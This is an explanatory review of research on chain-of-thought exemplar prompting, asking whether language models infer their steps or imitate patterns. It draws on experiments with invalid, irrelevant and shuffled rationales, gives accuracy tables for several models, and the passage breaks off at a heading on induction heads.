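# Pattern imitation versus logical inference in exemplar-prompted language models

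## What exemplars are and what the dispute is about

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It often answers a multi-step question better when the user first shows it a few solved examples, called exemplars, and better still when the exemplars include the working behind each answer. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) found that their model kept most of the gain even when the reasoning in the exemplars was invalid. This casts doubt on the idea that the model learns the method from the working. Researchers still disagree about what exemplars contribute, and about whether the steps a model writes are reasoning or an imitation of patterns.

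A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

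*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made it common to give a language model a task through text alone. In the paper's few-shot setting, the user writes several demonstrations of a task, typically 10 to 100 for GPT-3, followed by one unfinished case. The model completes the case by predicting what comes next, and its weights do not change. The present dispute is largely about whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from its training, and Brown and colleagues chose their terms to stay neutral on this question.

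### Chain-of-thought prompting

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google Research (2022) wrote eight exemplars for arithmetic word problems, with a rationale, meaning written reasoning steps, between each question and its answer. The two columns show one of these exemplars, slightly reworded, about a girl called Leah. One column shows it under standard prompting, where exemplars give only questions and answers, and the other shows it under chain-of-thought prompting, where exemplars also include rationales.

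| Part of the exemplar | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. They eat 35. How many are left? | Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. They eat 35. How many are left? |
| Rationale | (none) | Together they have 32 + 42 = 74. They eat 35, so 74 − 35 = 39 are left. |
| Answer | 39 | 39 |

A new question follows the exemplars, with its answer left blank. The model is most likely to continue with a number if the exemplars go straight from question to number, and with a series of steps if they contain rationales. The steps that the model itself writes are called its chain of thought. They can help because once "74" is in the text, every later run of the network has it as input and can start the subtraction from there. Without written steps, the network has to get from 32, 42 and 35 to 39 before it produces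 the first token of its answer.

On GSM8K, a test set of 1,319 grade-school word problems, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model and of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Models well below about 100 billion parameters gained nothing, and the small ones wrote fluent but illogical steps. Wei and colleagues also tried some simpler alternatives to a rationale before the answer. Accuracy was about the same as with standard prompting when they used a row of dots, which gives the model extra tokens but no content, or placed the rationale after the answer. A bare equation helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K.

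Wei and colleagues used "elicits reasoning" to mean that ordinary models, with no further training, produced multi-step solutions when the prompt contained rationales, and that standard prompting had therefore shown only a lower bound on what the models could do. The results do not settle whether the exemplars drew out an ability or taught one, since a model that learned the method from eight rationales would also have improved. Wei and colleagues also wrote of models learning from a few examples, and they expressly left open whether the network is "actually 'reasoning'".

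The term "chain-of-thought prompting" has since broadened. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, also lists a version without exemplars, in which an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" replaces them. We may learn a good deal about how models come to write steps from experiments on this version, but they are only indirect evidence about exemplars.

### Layers, attention heads and activations

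Some of the later evidence comes from inside the network, which in current large language models is usually a transformer. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each with attention heads and a feed-forward part. An attention head computes how relevant each earlier position in the text is to the current one, and brings over a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by relevance. The feed-forward part then processes each position on its own. Both add their results to that position's list, and after the last layer the network converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each, and each list is 12,288 numbers long.

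The network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular text at a given layer and position. When the text so far ends in "74 − 35 =", attention heads can bring in information from the positions of "74" and "35". They can also bring in information from the matching position in an exemplar earlier in the prompt, which is one way a model could copy.

Exemplars don't change a model's weights, so they can affect its answer only through its activations. An experimenter can therefore try to produce the same effect by changing activations directly, with no exemplars in the prompt. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many separately adjustable components called features, to look for features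 that differed between prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning and prompts asking for a direct answer. They then increased one such feature, in one layer, at the first token the model generated. With a direct-answer prompt, this raised LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5 to 73.3 percent, compared with 79.3 percent for the step-by-step prompt. But the step-by-step prompt used an instruction rather than exemplars, so the result applies to exemplars only if the two work in the same way.

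### Three separate questions

The question "Does the model reason or imitate?" combines several questions. One is what the model takes from the exemplars. From the Leah exemplar, it could take the layout, the habit of writing equations, the topic, or the method of adding two amounts and subtracting a third. Researchers usually investigate this with exemplar ablation, in which they damage or remove one feature of the exemplars and measure the change in performance.

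A separate question is how the model produces its own steps. Suppose the new problem gives Omar 18 stamps and his brother 27, and they sell 20. The model writes 18 + 27 = 45 and 45 − 20 = 25. It may have derived each step from the given facts and the earlier steps, using a rule that also works on new content, which is what "inference" means from here on. Or similar sequences may have been so common in the training data that these were the most likely tokens. A correct answer to a familiar kind of problem is consistent with both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers have to examine the network's internals or test it under distribution shift, on problems that differ from those in its training.

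Another question is faithfulness, the degree to which the written steps reflect what produced the answer. The network might have arrived at 25 in its layers before it wrote anything about stamps. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, but granted that a full account of the computation behind an answer was still missing. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares such chains to a person thinking out loud, which often but not always gives some insight into how the person is reasoning. Checking the chain for errors does not establish faithfulness. Wei and colleagues examined 50 chains that the model LaMDA wrote on problems it got right and found all but two logically and mathematically correct, but the model could still have reached those answers some other way. Researchers can test faithfulness more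 directly by altering the written steps and checking whether the answer changes.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A model might take only the layout from the Leah exemplar and still infer each step about the stamps. It might also take the method from the exemplar, apply it internally, and write out a chain that has little to do with that computation.

### Two senses of imitation

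The word "imitation" is also ambiguous, because a model can imitate its prompt or its training data. Prompt copying means reproducing the wording, layout or step pattern of the exemplars in the prompt. Training-pattern recall means producing steps because similar sequences were common in the training data, whatever the prompt shows.

Evidence against prompt copying is not evidence against recall of training patterns. If a model sees Leah's problem with a faulty rationale and then solves the stamp problem with correct steps, it has not copied the fault. But the correct steps may come from thousands of similar word problems in its training data, and the experiment cannot show whether they do. Wang and colleagues concluded from their ablations that models had already gained much of their "complex reasoning ability" in training. The ablations are good evidence that the ability came from training,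 since the faulty exemplars could hardly have supplied it. They do not settle whether the ability is reasoning, because recall would have produced much the same results on familiar word problems.

The same ambiguity affects sceptical findings. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) tested worked examples on a classical planning problem. The gains quickly vanished when the test problems were more general than the examples, although the same procedure solved both. The paper suggests that "basic pattern matching" explains the results better than learning a procedure from the prompt does. The model may have matched a pattern in the examples and failed to extend it to larger cases, or matched one from training that did not cover them. The finding does count against the textbook picture, in which the model learns a general method from the prompt.

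Copying from a prompt is also not always easy. In one of Wei and colleagues' toy tasks, the model has to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Elon Musk" gives "nk". The researchers acknowledge that the exemplars contain the whole solution, and the model need only repeat the steps with new letters. Small models still failed, while the largest PaLM solved nearly every case. It also solved some names of three and four words when the exemplars had only two, though with lower accuracy. There is no sharp line between copying a pattern and applying a rule, and how far a model can extend the pattern to new content is a better test of which it is doing than how closely its output resembles the prompt.

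### Three accounts of what exemplars do

On the prompt-copying account, exemplars supply a template that the model fills in. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) come closest to this view in *Text and Patterns*, where they argue that the steps in an exemplar mainly show the model "what" symbols to reproduce and may do little to teach it "how" to solve the problem.

On the task-identification account, exemplars are evidence about which of many possible tasks is wanted. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gave this account a mathematical form. To predict the next word of a document well, a model has to infer from the earlier sentences what kind of document it is, such as a short biography. Given a list of names, each followed by a nationality, the same model can infer what the examples have in common and continue the list accordingly.

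On the elicitation account, exemplars trigger an ability that the model acquired in training. They need not carry any information about the task, as they must on the task identification account, where they serve as evidence.

The accounts make different predictions for three kinds of experiment.

| Account | Exemplars made invalid | Exemplars removed | Exemplars replaced by an internal trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
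| Prompt copying | The model reproduces the faulty pattern and accuracy falls sharply | The gain disappears, since there is nothing to copy | No gain, since a trigger contains no template |
| Task identification | Little loss while the exemplars still point to the right task; a large loss when they point to another | A loss only where the question and instructions leave the task unclear | A gain only if the trigger has the same effect in the network as identifying the task |
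| Elicitation | Little loss while the exemplars still set off step-by-step work | No loss if an instruction or the model's own habit sets it off instead | Most of the gain returns |

The first row states prompt copying in its strict form. If the model copies only the outward form of a rationale, as Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's looser version allows, then faulty logic should do little harm as long as the form is intact. An experiment with invalid rationales can therefore rule out the strict version but not the looser one. Such an experiment also does little to separate task identification from elicitation, because a wrong rationale about Leah's chocolates still shows that the task is arithmetic and demonstrates working in steps.

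Removing the exemplars may not show what they contribute, because something else in the prompt may have the same effect. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that the larger Qwen2.5 models did about as well on mathematics without exemplars as with them, but every prompt included the instruction to reason step by step. The result is evidence against strict copying in these models. It fits task identification and elicitation about equally well, since the instruction could have identified the task or elicited the ability.

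The accounts are also compatible. A model may copy the phrase that introduces Leah's answer, use the exemplar as evidence that the next question calls for arithmetic, and thereby draw on an ability it already had. Wang and colleagues combine two of the accounts, interpreting the demonstrations as both specifying an output format and eliciting skills gained in training. The mixture may also differ between models. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, exemplars clearly raised the accuracy of older models such as LLaMA2-7B, which may have lacked the reasoning patterns that the Qwen2.5 models had acquired in training.

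## Experiments that put wrong reasoning into the exemplars

If a model copies the reasoning in its exemplars, faulty exemplars should lead it to write faulty solutions. Wang and colleagues tested this with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. They used 800 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K and all 125 questions in Bamboogle, a set of factual questions that take more than one step to answer, such as "Why did the founder of Versus die?"

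They started from published exemplars, eight for arithmetic and four for factual questions, and rewrote every rationale by hand. The opening statements, which repeat facts from the question, stayed in place, but the steps after them no longer led to the answer. The invalid version of the exemplar about Leah's chocolates goes like this, slightly reworded:

> Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42. So the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah does. They eat 35, and 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 − 6 = 39 are left. The answer is 39.

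The difference between the sisters has no bearing on how many chocolates are left, and the 6 is not based on anything in the problem. But each equation is arithmetically correct, as are the equations in the other seven exemplars. Most of the invalid rationales also end in the right answer. The exceptions are one arithmetic exemplar, about Michael's golf balls, which ends in 37 instead of 33, and two of the four factual exemplars.

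### How much of the gain survived

With standard prompting, text-davinci-002 solved 15.4 percent of the GSM8K problems. It solved 48.5 percent with valid rationales and 39.5 percent with invalid ones. Wang and colleagues summarise their results by saying that invalid rationales achieve "over 80-90% of the performance" of valid ones. For accuracy on GSM8K, the calculation behind this is

39.5 / 48.5 = 0.81.

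This ratio flatters the invalid rationales, because it also counts problems that the model could solve without any rationale. On the same measure, standard prompting achieves 32 percent of the performance. To find out how much of the benefit of rationales survived, we should first subtract the accuracy under standard prompting:

(39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4) = 24.1 / 33.1 = 0.73.

So the model kept about 73 percent of the gain. For Bamboogle, Wang and colleagues used an F1 score, which gives partial credit to an answer that overlaps with the right one. The model scored 20.6 with no reasoning in the exemplars, 45.2 with correct reasoning and 39.4 with wrong reasoning, so with wrong reasoning it kept 87 percent of the performance and 76 percent of the gain.

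The figures above 90 percent come from a different measure, the share of necessary intermediate results that appear in the model's chain of thought. That share fell only from 43.9 to 39.8 percent on GSM8K and from 45.2 to 44.4 percent on Bamboogle. Standard prompting produces no steps to score, so this measure has no baseline to subtract.

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other models: text-davinci-003, PaLM, and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained on worked solutions to arithmetic and factual questions.

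| Model and test | Standard prompting | Valid rationales | Invalid rationales | Share of performance kept | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, GSM8K | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 81% | 73% |
| text-davinci-002, Bamboogle | 20.6 | 45.2 | 39.4 | 87% | 76% |
| PaLM, GSM8K | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 86% | 76% |
| PaLM, Bamboogle | 31.0 | 54.8 | 46.1 | 84% | 63% |
| text-davinci-003, GSM8K | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 94% | 92% |
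| Flan-PaLM, GSM8K | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 101% | 101% |

The two models that did best on GSM8K, text-davinci-003 and Flan-PaLM, also lost the least accuracy there when the exemplars contained wrong reasoning. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the more a model has already learned about a kind of task, the less it depends on the content of the exemplars. Flan-PaLM is the clearest case, since its training included these tasks and it lost no accuracy on GSM8K.

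### What the model wrote after invalid exemplars

The chains of thought are better evidence about copying than the accuracy is. Wang and colleagues found that the chains text-davinci-002 wrote after the invalid exemplars looked much like those it wrote after valid ones. Although the reasoning in all eight invalid exemplars failed to support the answer, the model's own steps were almost always valid when its final answer was right. This is hard to reconcile with strict prompt copying, which would have led the model to combine numbers as pointlessly as the Leah exemplar does.

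The model also made similar mistakes with valid and invalid exemplars. Wang and colleagues classified the errors in the failed chains for 20 problems that the model solved only with the valid exemplars and 20 that it solved only with the invalid ones.

| Type of error | Failures with invalid exemplars | Failures with valid exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| One step missing | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
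| Misunderstood the problem | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

A moderate difference could easily go undetected in samples of 20. The last category is also broad and may include some chains that imitated a bad exemplar. But wholesale imitation would have produced a different mix of errors, which did not appear.

On 196 of the 800 GSM8K problems, only one of the two prompts led to a right answer. It was the invalid prompt on 62 of these and the valid prompt on the other 134. Wang and colleagues take the 62 as further evidence that the validity of the exemplars is not strongly connected to the quality of the model's output. This seems too strong. Any two prompts will disagree on some problems, and we would need to know how often two valid prompts disagree before concluding much from the 62. A split of 134 to 62 would also almost never occur by chance if the two prompts were equally good.

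The nine-point loss is larger than trivial changes to a prompt would explain. When Wang and colleagues edited the original valid exemplars for consistency, accuracy rose only from 48.1 to 48.5 percent. The loss was about the same for short and long problems. Valid rationales thus contributed something that invalid ones did not, though we can't tell from the experiment what it was.

Wang and colleagues note that the result can also be read as a failure. If the invalid exemplars define a task of their own, writing irrelevant working for each question, then the model failed to pick up that task and answered in its usual way instead. They worry that models may rely so heavily on prior knowledge that they miss important information in a prompt when it is unusual.

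### Harder tasks

Critics objected that these findings came from a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* by testing Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, on BIG-Bench Hard. The benchmark has 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. For each task, they wrote three exemplars with invalid reasoning that still reached the right answer. In one exemplar, the reasoning simplifies a logical expression by citing a rule that English does not permit multiple negatives. In another, it infers from tomorrow's date that today is a year earlier.

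Averaged over all the tasks, prompts with invalid rationales did almost as well as prompts with valid ones, and both beat prompts that gave only answers. Results varied a lot between tasks, and no kind of prompt was best on every one. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote each invalid exemplar once and did not tune it, so tuning might have improved the invalid prompts' results somewhat. Because the study compared only final answers, it extends Wang and colleagues' result on accuracy to harder tasks, but not their observation that the model's own steps were valid.

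While preparing their prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found that at least three of the exemplar sets Suzgun and colleagues had published for BIG-Bench Hard already contained errors. One rationale changes −41 to −61 halfway through a calculation, then gives −61 × −3 as 123. The correct product is 183, but 123 is the correct answer to the original problem. Another rationale has a wrong coordinate in a navigation problem. The third error is a misspelt name, which barely counts as faulty logic. Suzgun and colleagues confirmed all three. The errors suggest that a prompt can work despite mistakes, but this is weak evidence because nobody had compared the same prompts with and without them.

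### Placeholders and false equations

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh changed one component of the exemplars at a time, mainly using a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM. The model solved 10.11 percent of GSM8K problems with standard prompting and 27.37 percent with ordinary rationales.

In one test, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh replaced the numbers in the exemplars with Greek letters. An exemplar that had said Shawn started with 5 toys and ended with 5 + 4 = 9 now said he started with α and ended with α + λ = π. Accuracy was 25.70 percent, so the model kept about 90 percent of the gain. The exemplars here are not wrong, although this result sometimes appears alongside the work on invalid reasoning. The questions were changed to match, and the rationales remain reasonable if rather abstract solutions. The test shows that the model did not need to see any actual calculation.

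Their test of false patterns is closer to Wang and colleagues' experiment. For GSM8K they used false equations such as 5 + 3 = 7, and accuracy was 24.39 percent, which preserved about 83 percent of the gain. On questions about dates, false patterns made almost no difference (44.84 percent against 45.18). On a number-sorting task, accuracy rose from 60.6 to 64.8 percent.

The exception was the sports understanding task, where the model judges whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. A normal rationale states the player's sport, the activity's sport, and whether they match. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put the wrong sport into the rationales, accuracy dropped from 93.67 to 46.02 percent. Standard prompting gave 71.08 percent, and guessing would give about 50.

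This is the opposite of the arithmetic result. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the model could no longer connect the two statements, and may have been actively producing wrong answers. A possible reason is that sports understanding consists entirely of comparing two facts and answering yes or no, so a false fact in the exemplar disrupts the rule itself. A false sum in an arithmetic exemplar leaves the rest of the method intact.

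### False sums that lead to wrong answers

Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022) also used text-davinci-002 and GSM8K in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, with rationales taken from Wei and colleagues. They put false sums into the exemplars. In one, Leah and her sister have 32 + 42 = 62 chocolates, they eat 35, and 62 − 35 = 27 are left, so the exemplar gives 27 as its answer. With exemplars like this, accuracy fell from 57.5 to 16.5 percent, below the 26.5 percent achieved with standard prompting.

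They tried other kinds of damage too. In one version they left the intermediate total blank after "32 + 42 =", but the rationale still ended in 39. In another they gave each exemplar a rationale from a different exemplar. They also tested three more models: OPT-175B from Meta, the original GPT-3 (davinci), and text-davinci-001.

| Model (accuracy on GSM8K) | Standard prompting | Valid rationales | False sums | Total left blank | Rationale from another exemplar |
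|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 5.5 | 32.5 | 18.5 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| davinci | 7.5 | 26.0 | 17.0 | 21.0 | 3.0 |
| text-davinci-001 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 26.5 | 57.5 | 16.5 | 29.5 | 34.5 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that models rely on the actual computations in the exemplars and follow the demonstrated reasoning to some extent. But OPT and davinci kept about half of their gain despite the false sums, and only the two models with additional training to follow instructions lost all of it. Such training might make a model follow its exemplars more closely, errors included, but four models are too few to establish this. Wang and colleagues' results also suggest the opposite, since Flan-PaLM and text-davinci-003 had such training and were the least affected by invalid reasoning.

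Simple tasks gave a different result again. In the task of joining the last letters of two words, one altered exemplar gives y as the last letter of "Bill" and e as the last letter of "Gates", so its answer is "ye". With such exemplars, text-davinci-002 was still right 99.5 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent under standard prompting. It evidently followed the exemplars' method of finding and joining the last letters without copying their wrong letters.

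### How the two designs differ

Wang et al. and Ye et al. used the same model, the same test and largely the same exemplar questions. With invalid rationales in the exemplars, Wang et al. measured a large gain over standard prompting, while Ye et al. measured a loss. The two groups made the rationales invalid in nearly opposite ways.

| | Wang and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for Leah's chocolates | 42 − 32 = 10; 10 + 35 = 45; 45 − 6 = 39 | 32 + 42 = 62; 62 − 35 = 27 |
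| Method | Wrong for the question | Right for the question |
| Arithmetic | All equations true | The sum is false |
| Final answer | Right in seven of eight exemplars | Wrong |
| Pattern of errors | A different mistake in each exemplar | A false intermediate result each time |
| Accuracy with invalid exemplars | 39.5 (standard prompting 15.4) | 16.5 (standard prompting 26.5) |

The wrong final answers could explain the conflict. If the model uses the exemplars' answers to work out what it should produce, Wang and colleagues left that information almost intact, while Ye and colleagues corrupted it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) offers some support from a related kind of experiment, in which researchers give a model a ready-made chain of reasoning for the question it has to answer. A wrong answer line at the end of the chain did far more harm than corrupted steps before it. But wrong answers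 aren't always enough to cause harm, because they did none in the letter task.

False arithmetic in the exemplars might itself lower accuracy. A model can easily imitate 32 + 42 = 62 by making its own sums slightly wrong, and one wrong sum is enough to spoil an answer. Wang and colleagues' exemplars contain no false equations. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's do, but PaLM-62B lost only three points with them, so false arithmetic doesn't always lower accuracy much.

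It may also matter how consistent the errors are. Wang and colleagues' eight rationales each go wrong in a different way. One gets the right number of lollipops from an invented fact, that Jason has four times as many as Denny, and another divides by the price of Olivia's bagels. The rationales mostly share features of good solutions, such as starting from the given facts and using true equations. If a model copies only what its exemplars share, it would have picked up no fault from this prompt. It would still have had to learn the right method in training, but the result is weaker evidence about whether a model would copy a consistent fault.

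The studies' baselines also differ for unexplained reasons. Under standard prompting, text-davinci-002 scored 15.4 percent in one study and 26.5 percent in the other, so the problem samples or prompt details must have differed. This makes it risky to compare scores across the studies, but the difference can't explain their conflicting results, because each group compared its invalid prompt with its own baseline.

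None of these experiments separates the remaining explanations. To do that, researchers would need to test one model on one set of problems, using exemplars that cover every combination of true or false arithmetic, right or wrong final answers, and suitable or unsuitable methods. They would also need to read the model's reasoning chains, because an accuracy of 16.5 percent could result from false sums or from some other error in the solutions.

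### What can be inferred from an ablation

If accuracy stays high after a feature of the exemplars is damaged, we can infer that the model did not need that feature from these exemplars for this task, but not that it is unable to learn from it. A model that already knows how to solve word problems doesn't need Leah's rationale. But if the exemplars demonstrated an unfamiliar procedure, they might be the model's only source for the method, and invalid steps could make it fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, limiting their conclusion to the tasks they tested and calling for experiments on tasks where models have less prior knowledge.

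A drop in accuracy is also ambiguous, because damaging a rationale can both remove useful information and add misleading information. In Ye and colleagues' main result, text-davinci-002 scored 26.5 percent with no rationales and ten points lower with rationales that contained false sums. If the false sums had only made the rationales useless, the two scores should have been about the same, so the exemplars must have misled the model. This shows that the model responded to the content of the exemplars, but not that it needed correct sums to reason correctly.

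The exemplars with blank totals contained nothing false and their final answers were right, yet text-davinci-002's score fell from 57.5 to 29.5 percent. Perhaps the model left similar blanks in its own working and so had no intermediate total to calculate with. If so, it was copying the exemplars literally, even though the same model ignored Wang and colleagues' irrelevant steps.

### Repeats on later models

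All of these results come from models that newer ones have long surpassed. The later evidence is patchier, but it helps with some of the open questions.

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, asked GPT-4 to decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Standard prompting gave zero accuracy for most shift sizes. One exemplar that decoded a word letter by letter raised the average to 32 percent. They then corrupted the exemplar. In one version, the decoding steps gave random letters that spelled "wabi", but the final answer was still "stay". In another, the prompt described a shift of 13 places, but the exemplar used 14. Accuracy stayed about the same in both cases.

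This result agrees with Wang and colleagues, although the steps in this exemplar were false, while the equations in theirs were true. The final answer was still correct, as in most of their exemplars. The prompt also stated the rule in words, so GPT-4 could have followed that description and used the exemplar only for the layout.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest repeat of the 2022 experiments in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, using Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They tested false rationales and false answers separately. To make false rationales for GSM8K, they swapped the arithmetic operators, which would turn 32 + 42 = 74 into 32 − 42 = 74, and kept the right final answer. To make false answers, they kept the rationale and replaced the final number with a random one.

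With four or five exemplars, neither false rationales nor false answers made much difference. Accuracy declined as the number of exemplars grew, and with 40, either change roughly halved it on GSM8K and on questions about dates. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, false rationales did little harm, but false answers led the model to systematically give the opposite answer. This is easy with yes-or-no questions, because reversing every answer is a simple and consistent rule.

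Yang and colleagues' explanation is that a model relies on its training when it has few exemplars, and gives more weight to the prompt as contrary evidence accumulates. If they are right, the earlier finding that invalid reasoning does little harm depends partly on the small number of exemplars in the earlier prompts. Models would also be able to learn more from exemplars than Wang and colleagues' results suggest, but only when the prompt contains enough contrary exemplars.

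Their results narrow the conflict with Ye and colleagues but don't resolve it. Small numbers of false steps or false answers did little damage on their own. Ye and colleagues used both together, in rationales where the false sum leads to the false answer. This combination may mislead a model, or text-davinci-002 may have been unusually easy to mislead.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports a similar result for training data. It trained models on long worked solutions and found that errors within individual steps did much less damage than changes that broke the logical connection between steps. This isn't direct evidence about exemplars in a prompt, but it suggests that errors within steps may be fairly harmless in both settings.

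The invalid-rationale test is less informative for many recent models because strong models often gain nothing from exemplars, so an invalid rationale has no gain to remove. Exemplars can still affect these models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) studied reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of reasoning before answering, and found that valid exemplars could make them perform worse. When an exemplar was worded much like the question, the model often treated the two as the same problem and copied the exemplar's steps, and sometimes its conclusion.

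## Copying the surface form of the exemplars

The experiments with invalid rationales are evidence against the view that a model repeats its exemplars' reasoning step by step. But a model could still copy the exemplars' form without their reasoning. On this version of the prompt-copying account, a rationale is a template with slots. Leah's rationale becomes "Together they have A + B = C. They eat D, so C − D = E are left." For the problem about Omar's stamps, the model puts 18, 27 and 20 into the slots, changes "eat" to "sell", and computes the two results. It doesn't have to work out that the problem calls for an addition and then a subtraction, because the template already has them in that order.

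Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh similarly argue that the steps show the model "what" to write more than "how" to solve the problem. This would explain why PaLM did almost as well when Greek letters replaced the numbers in its exemplars, since the letters leave the template intact. Their other experiments with PaLM on GSM8K suggest that the words in the template matter at least as much as the equations.

| Rationale in the exemplars | Example | Problems solved |
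|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sentences about Shawn's toys, then 5 + 4 = 9 | 27.37% |
| Unusual word order | "With 5 toys, Shawn started" | 23.22% |
| Sentences without equations | Shawn's toys, but no sum | 21.46% |
| Other people and objects | Question about Shawn's toys, rationale about Teddy's cookies | 16.60% |
| Equation without sentences | 5 + (2 × 2) = 9 | 10.01% |
| None | (standard prompting) | 10.11% |

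Exemplars that contained only equations did not help, and PaLM's output suggests why. One question asked how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have. After the equation-only exemplars, PaLM wrote 5 + 2 + 10 = 17. After ordinary rationales, it first stated how many legs each kind of animal has and then reached the right answer, 48. After the mismatched rationales, PaLM often wrote a rationale that did not match the question, such as one about sweaters for a question about apples.

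### Where the words in a chain come from

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, measured this kind of slot-filling in six Llama and Gemma models. They listed words that indicate time or sequence ("before", "therefore"), actions ("add"), people and places, and numbers, then counted how many of these words in a model's chain also occurred in the exemplars or in the new question. Time and action words came more often from the exemplars, while on arithmetic problems numbers came more often from the question. We would expect this if models fill a frame from the exemplars with contents from the question.

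Yang, Zhao and colleagues also counted how often a chain of thought followed a fixed pattern of given quantities, an operation, a result and an answer sentence. In five models, this count correlated with accuracy on GSM8K at between 0.75 and 0.92. They infer that chain-of-thought prompting works mainly by producing a coherent structure, and much less through the logical correctness of individual steps.

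The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion. Almost any correct solution to a word problem contains quantities, an operation and a result, so accuracy and adherence to the pattern would be correlated even in a model that inferred every step. The comparison also includes exemplars written for other tasks, such as judging sentences about sport, which indicate the wrong task as well as having the wrong form for arithmetic.

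### Irrelevant and disordered rationales

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence, because they changed the form of the exemplars deliberately. They divided each rationale into its numbers and its wording, and damaged the relevance and coherence of each. A rationale is relevant if it uses the numbers in the question and is about the same people and things. It is coherent if its parts are in the right order, so that no step depends on a later one. They destroyed relevance by substituting random numbers or wording from an unrelated problem, and coherence by shuffling the parts.

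| Change to the rationale | Effect on the Leah exemplar | GSM8K accuracy | Bamboogle F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 + 42 = 74; 74 − 35 = 39 | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Numbers shuffled | 74 appears as Leah's own chocolates | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Wording irrelevant | Leah's numbers, but about Patricia's hair | 32.8 | 29.4 |
| Numbers irrelevant | 19 + 31 = 50; 50 − 29 = 21 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Wording shuffled | The sisters eat before we learn what they had | 25.8 | 32.1 |
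| Numbers and wording shuffled | Both of these disorders together | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Numbers and wording irrelevant | Patricia's hair, with 19, 31 and 29 | 11.0 | 23.9 |
| No rationale | Standard prompting | 15.4 | 20.6 |

All of these changes lowered text-davinci-002's scores more than the invalid reasoning had (39.5 and 39.4). With completely irrelevant rationales, the model did worse on GSM8K than with no rationales. Wang and colleagues read 20 of the model's chains from that condition and found that 15 were irrelevant to the question. When they shuffled only the wording, 14 of 20 chains were incoherent.

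These results are consistent with a model that copies the form of its exemplars but not their logic. Matching words and numbers is largely enough to tell whether a rationale is about the question, but not whether a step follows from the facts, which depends on what the problem means. The invalid exemplars kept Leah, her chocolates, the numbers 32 and 42, and a natural order of steps, so a model that copied only such features would have done nearly as well with them as with valid exemplars. When the exemplars were irrelevant and lacked those features, the model's own chains lacked them too.

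Still, the experiment does not isolate the effect of form. The random numbers carry through to the end of the rationale, so the irrelevant Leah exemplar ends in 21 instead of the correct answer, 39. Wrong answers might explain part of the loss, as they might in Ye and colleagues' experiment with false sums. They can't explain the loss from shuffled wording, where the exemplar still ends in 39. But putting the sentences in the wrong order damages the rationale's logic as well as its form.

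Many of the irrelevant chains returned to stock subjects, such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses, so they were not simple copies either. Wang and colleagues suspect these subjects are common in the mathematical part of the training data. If they are right, the exemplars led the model to ignore the question, and it fell back on patterns recalled from training. None of the changes affected Flan-PaLM much, so a model with enough training on a task may not copy even the form of the exemplars.

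### Induction heads

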